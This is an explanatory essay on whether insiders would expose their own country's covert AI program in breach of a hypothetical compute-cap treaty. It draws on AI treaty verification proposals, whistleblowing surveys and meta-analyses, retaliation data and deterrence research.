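# Why insiders would or would not expose their own country's covert AI program

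## What choice would an insider in a covert AI program face?

A covert AI program is AI development that a state runs or permits in secret, in breach of an international agreement it has joined. No such program could exist yet, because as of December 2026 no binding agreement limits how powerful an AI system a state may build. But researchers who study how such an agreement could work expect that some states would try to cheat, and they would rely partly on insiders to expose it. These insiders include researchers, engineers, data center workers and officials. Their jobs would give them knowledge of the program, but it is much less clear whether they would tell anyone. The nearest evidence comes from whistleblowing in ordinary organizations, from espionage and from the history of secret weapons programs, and none of it fits exactly.

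In a hypothetical case, two rival states have ratified a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a single AI model. (Training builds a model from data, using thousands of specialized chips for months.) Each state declares its large data centers to an international inspectorate, which checks compliance and keeps an office in both countries. In one of the states, an engineer maintains the chips at a data center whose declared work is weather simulation. Over several weeks, the engineer notices that the traffic between the chips looks like the training of a very large language model rather than weather simulation. The total computing power used is already well over the cap.

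The engineer asks a manager, who does not deny that the program exists. The manager says that the rival is cheating too, or is about to, that the proof is classified, and that this project is the country's only protection if the rival's program succeeds first. This argument is a form of defensive framing, which presents a breach as protection against a rival's cheating. It might be true, but the engineer has no way to check. About forty people know what the data center is really for, and all of them, like the engineer, have signed a secrecy agreement.

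### Whistleblower, leaker, spy or defector

Suppose the engineer decides on disclosure, which means telling someone outside the program. Four common words describe a person who does this. They differ in who receives the information, why the person hands it over and how much stays hidden.

| | Recipient | Typical motive | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower | Someone able to act on the wrongdoing, such as the inspectorate | To stop the breach | Often the person's name |
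| Leaker | The press or the public, without permission | To inform the public or force a response | Often the person's name, while the information comes out |
| Spy | A foreign state | Money, belief, resentment or pressure, often mixed | The person, the act and the fact that anything got out |
| Defector | A foreign state, after moving there | Safety, belief or a better life | Little, once the person has gone |

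The engineer already knows enough to become any of these. An engineer who describes the suspicious jobs to an inspector is a whistleblower, and one who describes them to a newspaper is a leaker. If the engineer secretly gives the description to the rival's embassy, and an official there asks for next month's logs too, the engineer is a spy. An engineer who flies to the rival state before talking is a defector.

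These cases are hard to tell apart by motive. Someone might go to the embassy only to save the treaty, having concluded that the inspectorate is slow or leaks, while someone else might go to the inspectorate for a reward. The recipients also overlap, because an inspectorate that confirms a breach will presumably tell the other party to the treaty, which is the rival. To the manager, the secret has reached the enemy in every case. Some draft AI treaties contain clauses to protect whistleblowers, but a government that is already breaking the treaty has good reason to call the insider a spy.

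### Why verification proposals count on insiders

States will hesitate to limit their own AI development if they cannot check that others do the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes six layers of verification. A full version of any layer could verify compliance alone, and several together would back one another up. One layer uses security features inside AI chips to log traces of what the chips do. Two more use outside devices, with one tapping the data that passes between chips and the other sensing quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

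The engineer could supply information for two of those layers, whistleblower programs and intelligence. A report to the inspectorate would fall under the first, and the same report to the rival's agents would fall under the second. A leak to a newspaper would not be part of the whistleblower programs that Baker and colleagues have in mind, which are narrow in scope and not public.

Whistleblower programs could start quickly because they need no new hardware. The chip and sensor layers still have unsolved technical problems, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around those layers until research has advanced a good deal. Whistleblower programs would also protect the technical layers, since a state that wants to fool a sensor or a chip needs people to find the flaw or tamper with the equipment, and those people could report it. One hardware security academic told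 Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps a handful of groups that are very good at attacking hardware, and that they know each other. An inspectorate might be able to identify most of the leading specialists and give each a chance to report.

A covert AI program would also involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named for three well-known models of 2023 and 2024: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The developers defined "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out many people who would notice a violation, such as the staff who build and maintain data centers. A hidden data center would involve still more people, including chip and power suppliers and procurement clerks.

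Under the reporting program that Baker and colleagues sketch, each state would have to send relevant employees on regular visits to a building that the inspectorate secures. Encrypted email would not be enough, because a state that films its engineers and controls their computers can block or alter messages. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long conversation would not give anyone away. During the visit, employees could read the parts of the state's declaration that concern their own work and say whether they are accurate. Even employees unaware of a breach could help expose it, because what they know may contradict the declaration. If the state sent impostors or left people out, the employees who did come could report that too.

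All of this assumes that the state lets its people leave and that some of them want to talk. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programs as unclear, because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A state could confine the violation to a small, vetted group that it keeps under surveillance, and use compartmentation to give each person only the information their task needs. Automation could shrink the group further as AI systems take over engineering work, a trend that has advanced considerably since the paper appeared. Some humans would probably remain, at least as leaders and data center staff.

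Baker and colleagues propose making people more willing to report through training, a workplace culture that respects reporting, financial rewards, and even asylum. The last two would make a whistleblower look somewhat like a paid spy or a defector. But they doubt that incentives would overcome a major state effort to compartmentalize work and build loyalty. Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more optimistic in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They also assume that well-resourced states would try to cheat, but they judge whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective and cite strong precedent.

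The value of that precedent depends on who reported whom. The best-documented whistleblower programs that Baker and colleagues cite belong to domestic regulators. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, and each award was 10 to 30 percent of the fines that the tip helped to bring in. Those programs pay people to inform on companies, whereas the engineer would be informing on the government itself, which also controls the police, so the caution of Baker and colleagues seems the better starting point.

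The chance of a leak depends on both the number of insiders and their loyalty. If each of *n* insiders has the same independent chance *p* of disclosing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 287 insiders, as many as OpenAI listed for GPT-4, and a 1 percent chance for each, the secret gets out about 94 percent of the time. With forty insiders, as in the scenario, the figure drops to 33 percent. If the state keeps all 287 but reduces *p* to 0.1 percent by making them more loyal, it drops to 25 percent. These values of *p* are made up, and finding realistic ones is most of the difficulty. The insiders' decisions would also be correlated, because people who have passed the same vetting, heard the same briefing about the rival and fear the same prosecutor will tend to stay silent together. This makes a large staff less of a safeguard than the formula suggests.

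### What has to happen before an insider speaks

The value of *p* depends on five steps. The engineer has to recognize the breach, judge it to be wrong, feel responsible for acting, see a recipient worth telling and accept the consequences. Someone with even odds at each step would complete all five about 3 times in 100. Real decisions don't always follow this order, and some people will decide whether to accept the consequences before they consider anything else. The sequence helps organize the evidence, but nobody has tested it on a case like this one.

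The engineer in the scenario has already recognized the violation, but many insiders would not. A technician in an undeclared data center may not know that it is missing from a declaration. A researcher may know the model well without ever seeing how much computing power was used to train it. Baker and colleagues list the kinds of employees who would have information about each type of violation, but those employees may not understand what the information means. The history of secret weapons programs is the most useful evidence here, since those programs also divided up knowledge on purpose. The comparison is imperfect because AI training leaves traces in power use and chip allocation that even quite junior staff can see.

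The insider must next judge whether the breach is wrong, and defensive framing affects this judgment most. An engineer who believes a manager's claim that the project is defensive may see it as regrettable but necessary, or even as what keeps other countries from cheating on the treaty. Relevant evidence includes what AI researchers say about national security work, what they have done when their employers took it on, and the reasons weapons scientists gave for staying. The judgment also depends on how insiders view their own government. Those views surely differ between countries, which is a problem for the idea, around since the 1950s, that citizens could report their state's treaty violations.

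Even an engineer who thinks the project is wrong can leave the matter to someone else. If forty people know about it, several of them more senior, any of them could speak. Research on whistleblowing in companies and public agencies is strongest on this point, because it compares employees who saw wrongdoing and reported it with those who saw it and kept quiet. It also finds that more people say they would report wrongdoing than actually do. Most of that research covers workplace wrongdoing that is already illegal, so it probably overstates how readily people would act against their own state.

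A usable recipient is one that the engineer can reach safely and that can act on the report. The engineer's report alone might be inconclusive, since unusual chip traffic can have innocent explanations. Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspectorate with inconclusive evidence could first ask the state for clarification, then investigate particular sites or staff, then demand more intrusive checks, and in an extreme case ask the state to switch off some of its computing clusters during the inquiry. An insider who expects the inspectorate only to ask for clarification has little reason to risk reporting. The evidence on this step comes mainly from the design of inspection regimes and from the law, which determines whether an insider may report to an inspectorate.

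The last factor is retaliation, meaning harm done to a person because they reported. It runs from dismissal to prosecution, and a state that treats disclosure as treason can go further than any employer. Studies of retaliation and the record of prosecutions show what people risk. Espionage files describe people who accepted the highest risks, and sometimes include their reasons. But these files are a skewed sample, because they mostly cover people who were caught or later told their story, and contain little about the much larger number who had access to secrets and kept them.

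### Which agreements exist in December 2026

The engineer's treaty is still hypothetical. States have negotiated a binding treaty on AI, but it does not limit the training of powerful models. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It reports that the convention had 21 signatories in June 2026 and that the European Union ratified it in May. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members.

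The United States and China have held talks and reached some spoken understandings. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The understanding concerns the use of AI in war, so a state could honor it completely while training a model of any size. At the same meeting,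 Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, Euronews, 2026).

A real limit is still only a proposal. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both countries. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal on the pace of development that would leave it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to use threats to get a mutual deal.

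In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers announced new commitments in connection with a proposed slowdown, which Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed. These are voluntary company pledges, so if a company drops one, neither it nor its government breaks a treaty. An employee who exposed a broken pledge today would be reporting on an employer and would have no international inspectorate to go to.

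## Who reports wrongdoing inside organizations?

Most research on whistleblowers concerns companies and public agencies, where an employee notices fraud, waste or danger and usually tells a manager. Telling a manager is a much milder step than an engineer would take by disclosing their country's covert AI program to an inspectorate.

Even so, many employees who observe wrongdoing don't report it. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer, 2024) cites a survey of a military base where only 26 percent of employees who had observed wrongdoing reported it, and a survey of Australian public employees where 39 percent did. *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents* (Vadera, Aguilera and Caza, 2009) gives a rate of 52 percent for US employees. In a 2018 business survey, the rate was about 70 percent. These surveys asked about different kinds of wrongdoing,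 and privately telling a supervisor often counts as reporting, so no single figure deserves much weight.

### Which people report?

The best-known meta-analysis of this research is *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005). They statistically combined earlier studies, using 193 correlations from 26 samples with a total of 18,781 people, and separated people who said they would report wrongdoing from those who had reported it. Personal traits, working conditions and features of the wrongdoing were all more strongly correlated with intending to report than with reporting.

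| | Saying one would report | Having reported |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | No relation (r = −0.01) | Small positive relation (r = 0.19) |
| Higher job level | Positive | Positive |
| Workplace climate that favors reporting | Positive | Positive |
| Threat of retaliation | Negative | No relation |
| Greater age | Positive | Too few studies |

A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 knowing one thing doesn't help predict the other. Suppose that half of a group of witnesses like their jobs and that half of the whole group report. With a correlation of 0.19 between job satisfaction and reporting, about 60 in 100 of the satisfied witnesses would report, against about 40 in 100 of the dissatisfied. That difference matters across thousands of people but is little help in predicting what any one engineer will do, because job satisfaction would account for only about 4 percent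 of the variation in who reports. Fischer and colleagues call correlations between 0.1 and 0.2 small and those of 0.3 and above large.

The finding on job satisfaction is evidence against the idea that whistleblowers are mostly malcontents, but it does not show that contented people speak up more. Bjørkelo and Bye point out in *On the Appropriatness of Research Design* that researchers measured satisfaction after people had reported or kept quiet, and only among those who still worked there. Some employees may therefore have been happier because their report went well, and anyone who lost their job for reporting was left out.

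Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also found that women and longer-serving employees were somewhat more likely to have reported. Later reviews suggest that such traits are unreliable predictors. In *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues (2021) reviewed twelve studies on gender, of which five found women more willing to report and seven found men more willing. Vadera and colleagues found inconsistent results for factors including age, length of service, personal morality and attachment to the organization. They consider rank one of the more consistent factors, but some of the studies they cover found it had no effect.

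Personality traits have not predicted reporting any better. Extraversion had a correlation of 0.26 with reporting in one study that Fischer and colleagues list and 0.09 in another. A trait that covers sincerity and fair-mindedness had a correlation of 0.30 in an economic game and 0.02 in a laboratory experiment. Fischer and colleagues attribute these results to weak theory and small samples rather than a true absence of effects. They may be right, but nobody can yet use a personality test to identify future whistleblowers.

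### Do people do what they say they would?

The intention-action gap is the difference between how many people say they would report wrongdoing and how many do. It matters a great deal for this literature because 54 percent of the 217 studies that Nicholls and colleagues reviewed asked people what they would do in an imaginary case. Only 14 percent dealt with past events. The problem is worse for a covert AI program, since anyone studying AI researchers can ask them only about imaginary cases.

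Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found just two studies that measured both whether people intended to report wrongdoing and whether they did, with an average correlation of 0.05. In the example of the satisfied witnesses, that would mean about 52 or 53 reports per 100 people who intended to report and 47 or 48 per 100 who did not. If that correlation is accurate, asking people whether they would report is almost useless for predicting whether they will.

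Bjørkelo and Bye give good reasons not to take the correlation between intended and actual reporting at face value. In one of the two studies, researchers asked fast-food workers whether they would report a colleague who took or gave away french fries, and whether they had reported such a theft in the past year. The correlation was 0.18. But this compares a present intention with past behavior, and a worker who reported a theft and suffered for it may have decided never to do so again. In a different study, bank employees who had reported before were less willing to report again. A better study would record intentions first and then wait for real wrongdoing, but Bjørkelo and Bye could not find one.

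A laboratory experiment from 2012 avoids the problem of timing by staging the wrongdoing. An experimenter made an unethical request of 149 participants, asking each to write a message in support of a study on sensory deprivation. Participants could comply, refuse or report the experimenter to the university's ethics committee, which only required ticking a box on a form and putting it in a mailbox. Of the participants, 77 percent complied, 14 percent refused and 9 percent reported the experimenter. When the researchers asked a separate group of 138 people to predict their own behavior, only 4 percent thought they would comply.

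This gap is very large, even though participants had almost nothing to lose by reporting. But they had only a short time to decide after the experimenter made the request and left the room, while an insider might have months, and they may not have been sure the request was wrong. Different people made the predictions and faced the request, so the experiment shows that people overestimate themselves on average, but not whether those who feel surest of themselves are the ones who act. Only about 14 people reported, so the researchers' failure to find personality differences between those who obeyed, refused and reported is weak evidence that none exist.

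Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, defends the use of stated intentions in whistleblowing research, drawing on a survey of 1,416 employees of companies in China, Germany and Russia. Almost one in five had suspected a serious economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company, and they said whether they had reported it. The others imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). To compare the groups, Oelrich scored reporting as 5 and staying silent as 1. The employees who had suspected a real crime averaged 2.70, which means about 42 percent had reported it. The others averaged 3.35, a little above "undecided."

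The gap here is far smaller than in the laboratory, perhaps because people could admit doubt on the scale. Oelrich found that, on the whole, the same considerations matter in both groups. Employees were less likely to report if they feared retaliation, and more likely to if their companies had compliance measures such as a code of conduct, training or a compliance officer. Gender, rank and length of service made no difference in either group.

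These considerations carried different weight in the real and imaginary cases, though. Among the real witnesses, each extra point of fear on a five-point scale went with a drop of about 8 percentage points in the chance of reporting. In the imaginary cases, the effect of fear on the rating was only a quarter as large. This difference nearly disappears when the comparison includes only people who gave the most definite answers, so it depends on the method. Still, it makes sense that fear would matter more when people face real consequences.

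The meta-analysis, however, found no relation between the threat of retaliation and actual reporting, and neither did *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) among US federal employees. Timing may again explain much of this. Dungan and colleagues used a survey that asked witnesses how much fear would affect their decision if they saw wrongdoing tomorrow, and those who had already reported knew how it had turned out, which may have affected their answers. Oelrich's question was better because it asked witnesses to recall what they had feared before deciding, although people who kept quiet have a motive to remember being afraid. Fear probably does deter people, but these surveys cannot show how much. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran concluded that a whistleblower's circumstances probably predict retaliation better than personal traits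 do.

Stated intentions are therefore a poor guide to how many people will report wrongdoing, but a better guide to what will sway them. If most AI researchers told a pollster that they would expose a treaty breach, we should expect far fewer to do so. Their answers about which kinds of breach or which recipients of the report would make them more willing would be more reliable.

### What sways a witness?

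Dungan and colleagues had unusually good data on who reports wrongdoing, from a 2010 survey that 42,020 US federal employees answered. Of these, 3,770 had personally observed illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. The main analysis compared 1,764 who reported it to someone able to act with 1,312 who told nobody. It left out about 600 who had told only friends, family, co-workers or an unnamed "other."

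The analysis condensed the questionnaire into 14 factors and tested them all at once. Concern for other people and for society was the strongest predictor of reporting. Each extra point on its five-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32, which would raise a 57 percent chance (the average among the 3,076 people in the analysis) to 64 percent. Loyalty, which the survey defined as worry about getting someone in trouble, damaging the agency's reputation or looking disloyal to colleagues, made reporting less likely. Each extra point of loyalty lowered the same 57 percent chance to about 54 percent.

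The result for loyalty is fragile. Its effect became marginal once Dungan and colleagues accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much money it cost, while concern for others still mattered. People may also have described their values in a way that justified what they had already done. To check this, the researchers asked 150 US workers online about their values before asking about an imaginary case. Only concern for others and loyalty predicted the answers. Asking about values first addresses the problem of order, but the study again relies on what people say they would do.

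These workers also ranked the 14 factors by how much they thought each would matter to someone at their organization. They ranked fear of reprisal and protection from it among the most important, concern for others ninth, and loyalty eleventh. So people may misjudge why people report wrongdoing, as well as how ready they are to do it themselves. A treaty designer who relied on such opinions would probably put too much effort into protection and too little into explaining why a breach is dangerous.

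**Seriousness.** Witnesses are more likely to report a serious wrong, and reviewers agree on this more than on almost any personal trait. In the surveys behind *Blowing The Whistle*, US federal employees rated saving lives as more important to their decision than any punishment or reward for themselves. Insiders may not see a treaty breach as that serious, even if the treaty exists to prevent a catastrophe, because the harm would be a future possibility and nobody would have been injured yet. An engineer who doubts that powerful AI is dangerous would see little more than a broken rule. People can also explain a wrong away. *Examining Whistleblowing Intention* (2022), a study of telecom employees in Pakistan, found that rationalization changed how the seriousness of a wrong and the threat of retaliation affected willingness to report. A manager who describes the covert program as defensive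 gives the engineer a way to rationalize it.

In data from Dungan and colleagues, each one-point increase in doubt about having enough proof, or about whether the activity was serious enough, lowered the odds of reporting by 17 percent. The effect is probably stronger for covert AI programs. Federal employees who suspect a corrupt contract can often look at the contract. An engineer who suspects a covert AI program may have only a pattern of chip traffic, partly because compartmentation is meant to keep anyone from piecing together more.

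**Role responsibility.** People who regard reporting wrongdoing as part of their job do it more often. Vadera and colleagues found this to be one of the most consistent results in the field, and studies of internal auditors, federal employees and people who witnessed misconduct by their peers all support it. This is encouraging for a treaty, because a government can make reporting a job duty. Baker and colleagues propose compulsory visits to the inspectorate, which would make answering questions about the state's declaration a routine task. An engineer who only has to answer truthfully does not need to see themselves as a whistleblower. However, a state that intends to cheat could teach its staff that their real duty is secrecy.

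**Closeness to the wrongdoer.** The 2005 meta-analysis found, surprisingly, that people seemed more willing to report wrongdoers to whom they were close. Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis (2022), in *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing*, attributed this to two meanings of "close", personal closeness and closeness in rank. They combined 22 experiments with 4,316 participants. Willingness to report fell by 0.46 standard deviations when the wrongdoer was a friend or a member of the same group, so the average person in that position was less willing than about two-thirds of the people judging someone more distant. Willingness rose by 0.34 standard deviations when the wrongdoer was near the witness in rank rather than far above. All of the experiments measured only intentions to report.

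Both results suggest that an engineer in a covert program would be less likely to report a breach. A report would expose the people who ordered it, who rank far above the engineer, and the people who carry it out, who are the few colleagues the engineer can talk to about work.

**Support and results.** Formal rules alone seem to have little effect on whether people report wrongdoing outside their organization. In Sims and Keenan's *Predictors of external whistleblowing* (1998), a survey of business students, supervisors' support and informal policies predicted outside reporting, but formal policies did not. Oelrich found that formal measures mattered more, mostly for reports of fraud that a company would want to hear about, but even there they did not reduce employees' fear of retaliation. The federal employees in *Blowing The Whistle* cared more about whether the agency would act on a report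 than about unpleasant consequences for themselves. Dungan and colleagues found that witnesses reported more often if they understood what oversight bodies do.

An inspectorate could apply the last two findings by publishing what happens after a tip arrives, how quickly inspectors visit a site, and what past reports achieved. But it would have no past reports to show for the first several years, and the accused state might block the visit.

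### When the employer is the state

Almost all of this evidence comes from situations in which at least part of the organization, or the government above it, wants to know about the wrongdoing, and that shapes where reports go. Of the 1,764 federal whistleblowers, 1,405 reported only within their own agency, 272 reported both inside and outside it, and 87 reported only to an outsider. Those 87 are about 2 percent of everyone who had observed wrongdoing. The outside recipients were mostly other American institutions, such as Congress, the police, a union or the press. The survey's list of possible recipients did not include a foreign government or an international body.

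Many fraud cases also begin with an internal complaint. Under the US False Claims Act, private citizens can sue companies that have defrauded the government. More than half of the employees who bring such suits complained inside the company first, according to *Who Blows the Whistle?*, a research summary by the advocacy group TAF. Only 4 percent of them came from upper management, and 59 percent were ordinary line workers. These figures are consistent with the finding that higher-ranking witnesses report more readily, because companies have many more workers than executives. But they suggest that an inspectorate should not limit its attention to senior scientists.

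Reporting a covert program internally could help only if some part of the state, such as a parliament or the ministry that negotiated the treaty, did not know about the program and would object to it. The engineer in the hypothetical case has already told a manager, who responded with a justification. Going further up would reach officials who approved the breach, and each attempt would mark the engineer as a risk. The large majority of whistleblowers in the surveys told a supervisor and went no further. People who did the same in a covert program would never reach the inspectorate.

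Federal employees were more likely to keep a report inside their agency if they considered the agency fair or if it had taught them about their rights. Moral concerns made no clear difference to whether they reported inside or outside. A state that treats the staff of its secret program well may therefore keep their complaints within the program. Concern for others might not lead staff to expose the program either. Dungan and colleagues measured this concern partly by asking how much people valued public service and whether they would make great sacrifices for their agency. Someone with a high score could decide that the public they serve is the nation, and that the program protects it. Few workplace studies have had to consider this conflict between loyalties.

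The federal data allow a rough guess at *p*, the chance that one insider discloses. Of the federal employees who witnessed wrongdoing, 2.3 percent reported it only to an outsider. If each of the forty people who know about the data center had the same chance of doing so, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would is about 61 percent. If each person's chance were a tenth as high, the figure would be about 9 percent. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth for ordinary insiders, because the federal employees were acting lawfully and reporting to their own country's institutions. But most of those employees had seen wasted money, and only 4 percent had seen a danger to public health or safety. An engineer who believed that the program could cause a catastrophe would have a stronger reason to speak than nearly anyone in the survey.

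## How much does fear of retaliation and prison deter disclosure?

An engineer who exposes a covert AI program could lose their career and perhaps go to prison for years. Nobody has measured how much that threat deters people inside a secret program. The closest figures come from whistleblowing surveys of US federal employees, who risked their careers but rarely prison. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that hears these employees' appeals, has run the surveys since 1980.

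### How often do federal employees suffer for reporting?

The figures below for 1983 and 1992 come mainly from the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993), and those for 2010 from its report *Blowing The Whistle*. The share who reported in 2010 is calculated from counts that Dungan and colleagues published.

| | 1983 | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw illegal or wasteful activity in the past year | 23% | 18% | 11% |
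| Of those, told someone other than family, friends or co-workers | 30% | 50% | About 47% |
| Of those who reported, said others knew they were the source | No figure | 53% | 43% |
| Of those known to be the source, perceived reprisal or threats of it | 24% | 37% | 36% |

Multiplying the last two figures for 2010 gives the average whistleblower about a 15 percent chance of both exposure and reprisal. Among the known sources in 2010, 44 percent said that nothing had happened to them, and 7 percent said that management had given them credit. In the Merit Systems Protection Board's first survey, in 1980, those figures were 55 and 11 percent, according to its *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984).

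Most of the reprisals left little paperwork. Of the roughly 400 people who described reprisals or threats in 2010, 64 percent said that colleagues or managers had shunned them, 54 percent described verbal harassment, and 50 percent had received a poor performance appraisal. Only 9 percent said that their agency had fired them. Even that is surprisingly high, because the Board surveys only current employees, so these people must have returned to their jobs or found new ones in government. The surveys omit anyone who left federal service for good, so they understate the worst outcomes.

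Employees can also be wrong about why they received a bad appraisal. The Board warns that its data on perceptions cannot show what actually happened, according to Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023). But perceived reprisal deters people whether or not the perception is accurate. Colleagues who believe that a whistleblower's career ended because of a report will be more careful themselves. The share of federal employees who perceived reprisal for whistleblowing rose from 8.1 percent in 2010 to 14.3 percent in 2016, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination*.

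In 1992, 43 percent of those who perceived reprisals or threats did nothing in response. Taking action seldom helped the rest, of whom 9 percent said the agency withdrew the reprisal and 45 percent said they got into more trouble.

Some whistleblowers are much more likely than average to face retaliation. Near and Miceli's *Retaliation Against Whistle Blowers* (1986) linked retaliation in early Board data to weak support from managers, serious wrongdoing and reporting to outsiders. Rothschild and Miethe's *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (1999) found that retaliation was especially severe when the misconduct was systemic, meaning part of the organization's normal business. The link with outside reporting may partly run the other way, because some people go to outsiders only after their managers have punished them for an internal complaint.

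All of these conditions would apply to the hypothetical engineer. The managers approved the breach, the breach is the whole purpose of the project, and the inspectorate is an outsider. The chance of reprisal after exposure is therefore probably much higher than 36 percent in a covert program, and the reprisals would be harsher than a bad appraisal.

### Does fear or futility explain more of the silence?

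In 1992 the Board asked employees who had seen wrongdoing and not reported it why they had stayed silent. The most common reason, given by 59 percent, was that they did not think anything would be done. Another 33 percent feared retaliation at work, 28 percent considered reporting too great a risk, and 20 percent feared that someone would reveal their identity. Only 10 percent thought that nothing *could* be done, so most of those who expected no action seem to have doubted the willingness of the people in charge to act more than their ability.

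The Board's results may understate fear relative to futility, the most common answer, because the Board split fear across three answers and let people choose several. The share who gave at least one of those three could be anywhere from 33 percent, if the same people chose all of them, to 81 percent, if nobody chose more than one. People may also find it easier to blame an indifferent agency than to admit that they were afraid.

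When all employees were asked about a hypothetical case in the 2010 survey, 54 percent said that believing nothing would be done would affect their decision whether to report, and 37 percent said the same of fear of being suspended, demoted or fired. This fits the conclusion of *Blowing The Whistle* that employees care more about results than about personal risk.

Another comparison in the same report supports that conclusion less than it seems to. In it, 90 percent of employees called corrective action important, and only 62 percent said the same of protection from reprisal. But the published answers about protection add up to just 77 percent, while those for the other questions add up to about 100. One number is probably a misprint, and the 62 percent should likely be about 85. Slightly more employees rated protection "very important" than corrective action, 59 percent to 57.

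The change over time is better evidence that fear alone does not determine whether people report. Between 1983 and 1992, the share of known sources who perceived reprisals or threats rose from 24 to 37 percent, yet the share of witnesses who reported rose from 30 to 50 percent. Congress strengthened legal protection in 1989, and agencies began asking employees to point out problems, which may also have increased reporting. Still, the result would be strange if fear were the main deterrent. What was at stake also affected whether witnesses reported. In 1992, 78 percent of those who saw a danger to public health or safety reported it, compared with 35 percent of those who saw someone use an official position for personal benefit.

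For ordinary wrongdoing, the belief that reporting would achieve nothing probably explains at least as much silence as fear does. Both deterrents would be stronger in a covert program, where the state threatens heavier punishment and can obstruct the inspectors.

### The expected-cost model

Fear and futility both fit into a simple model of deterrence, which economists have used since Gary Becker applied it to crime in the 1960s. A person discloses if:

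chance that the report works × value of stopping the breach > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose the engineer rates the full penalty, including prison, as a loss of 100 and stopping the breach as a gain of 60. The engineer sees a 25 percent chance that a report would work and a 20 percent chance of detection. Disclosing has an expected gain of 15 and an expected loss of 20, so the engineer stays silent. Small changes in the estimates can reverse the decision.

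| Change from the starting point | Expected value | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 20 | Silence |
| Chance of detection doubles to 40% | 15 | 40 | Silence |
| Penalty doubles to 200 | 15 | 40 | Silence |
| Chance of detection halves to 10% | 15 | 10 | Disclosure |
| Chance that the report works doubles to 50% | 30 | 20 | Disclosure |

The state sets the penalty and has the most influence over the chance of detection. The inspectorate can hide its sources better and act on their reports more reliably, though it cannot shorten a prison sentence. Either improvement would be enough in this example, but the numbers are invented.

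In the model, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but real people do not seem to weigh the two equally.

### Does certainty deter more than severity?

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters crime much more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest deterrent effect, while putting police where they make arrest look likely can have a substantial one.

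This may be because many people do not know what sentence a crime carries, and because a tenth year in prison is too far off to matter much in a decision made today. Another possible reason is that much of the damage comes with the arrest, when people can lose their jobs and reputations before any trial.

If the same holds for insiders, a state would gain little by raising the maximum sentence for disclosure from twenty years to thirty. It would gain more by logging who opens which file and checking phones. Detection is also easier in a small program. One inspector general told the Board that promises of anonymity often fail because wrongdoers can work out from circumstantial evidence who talked. Another advised employees against anonymity when only a few people know the facts, because open reporting at least makes it easier to prove retaliation later.

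Investigators can quickly identify a leaker when few people had access to the secret, as a 2017 criminal case shows. Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had mailed a classified report to a news site. According to the FBI, an audit found that only six people had printed the document, and of those six, only Winner's work computer showed email contact with the site. A court later sentenced her to more than five years in prison. In the hypothetical program, forty people know the secret and perhaps a quarter of them could describe the traffic between the chips, so a leak about that traffic would leave few suspects. That risk is a strong argument for the compulsory visits that Baker and colleagues propose, since the visits single nobody out.

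Nagin's conclusion may not apply to people who act from conviction, because the studies he reviewed mostly concern ordinary crimes committed for personal gain. Someone who believes that a program could kill millions of people may accept near-certain punishment. Harsh measures may even provoke such people. LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) examined six British measures against political violence in Northern Ireland and found more support for a backlash than for deterrence. But armed militants are a poor comparison for AI engineers, partly because militants have a movement behind them.

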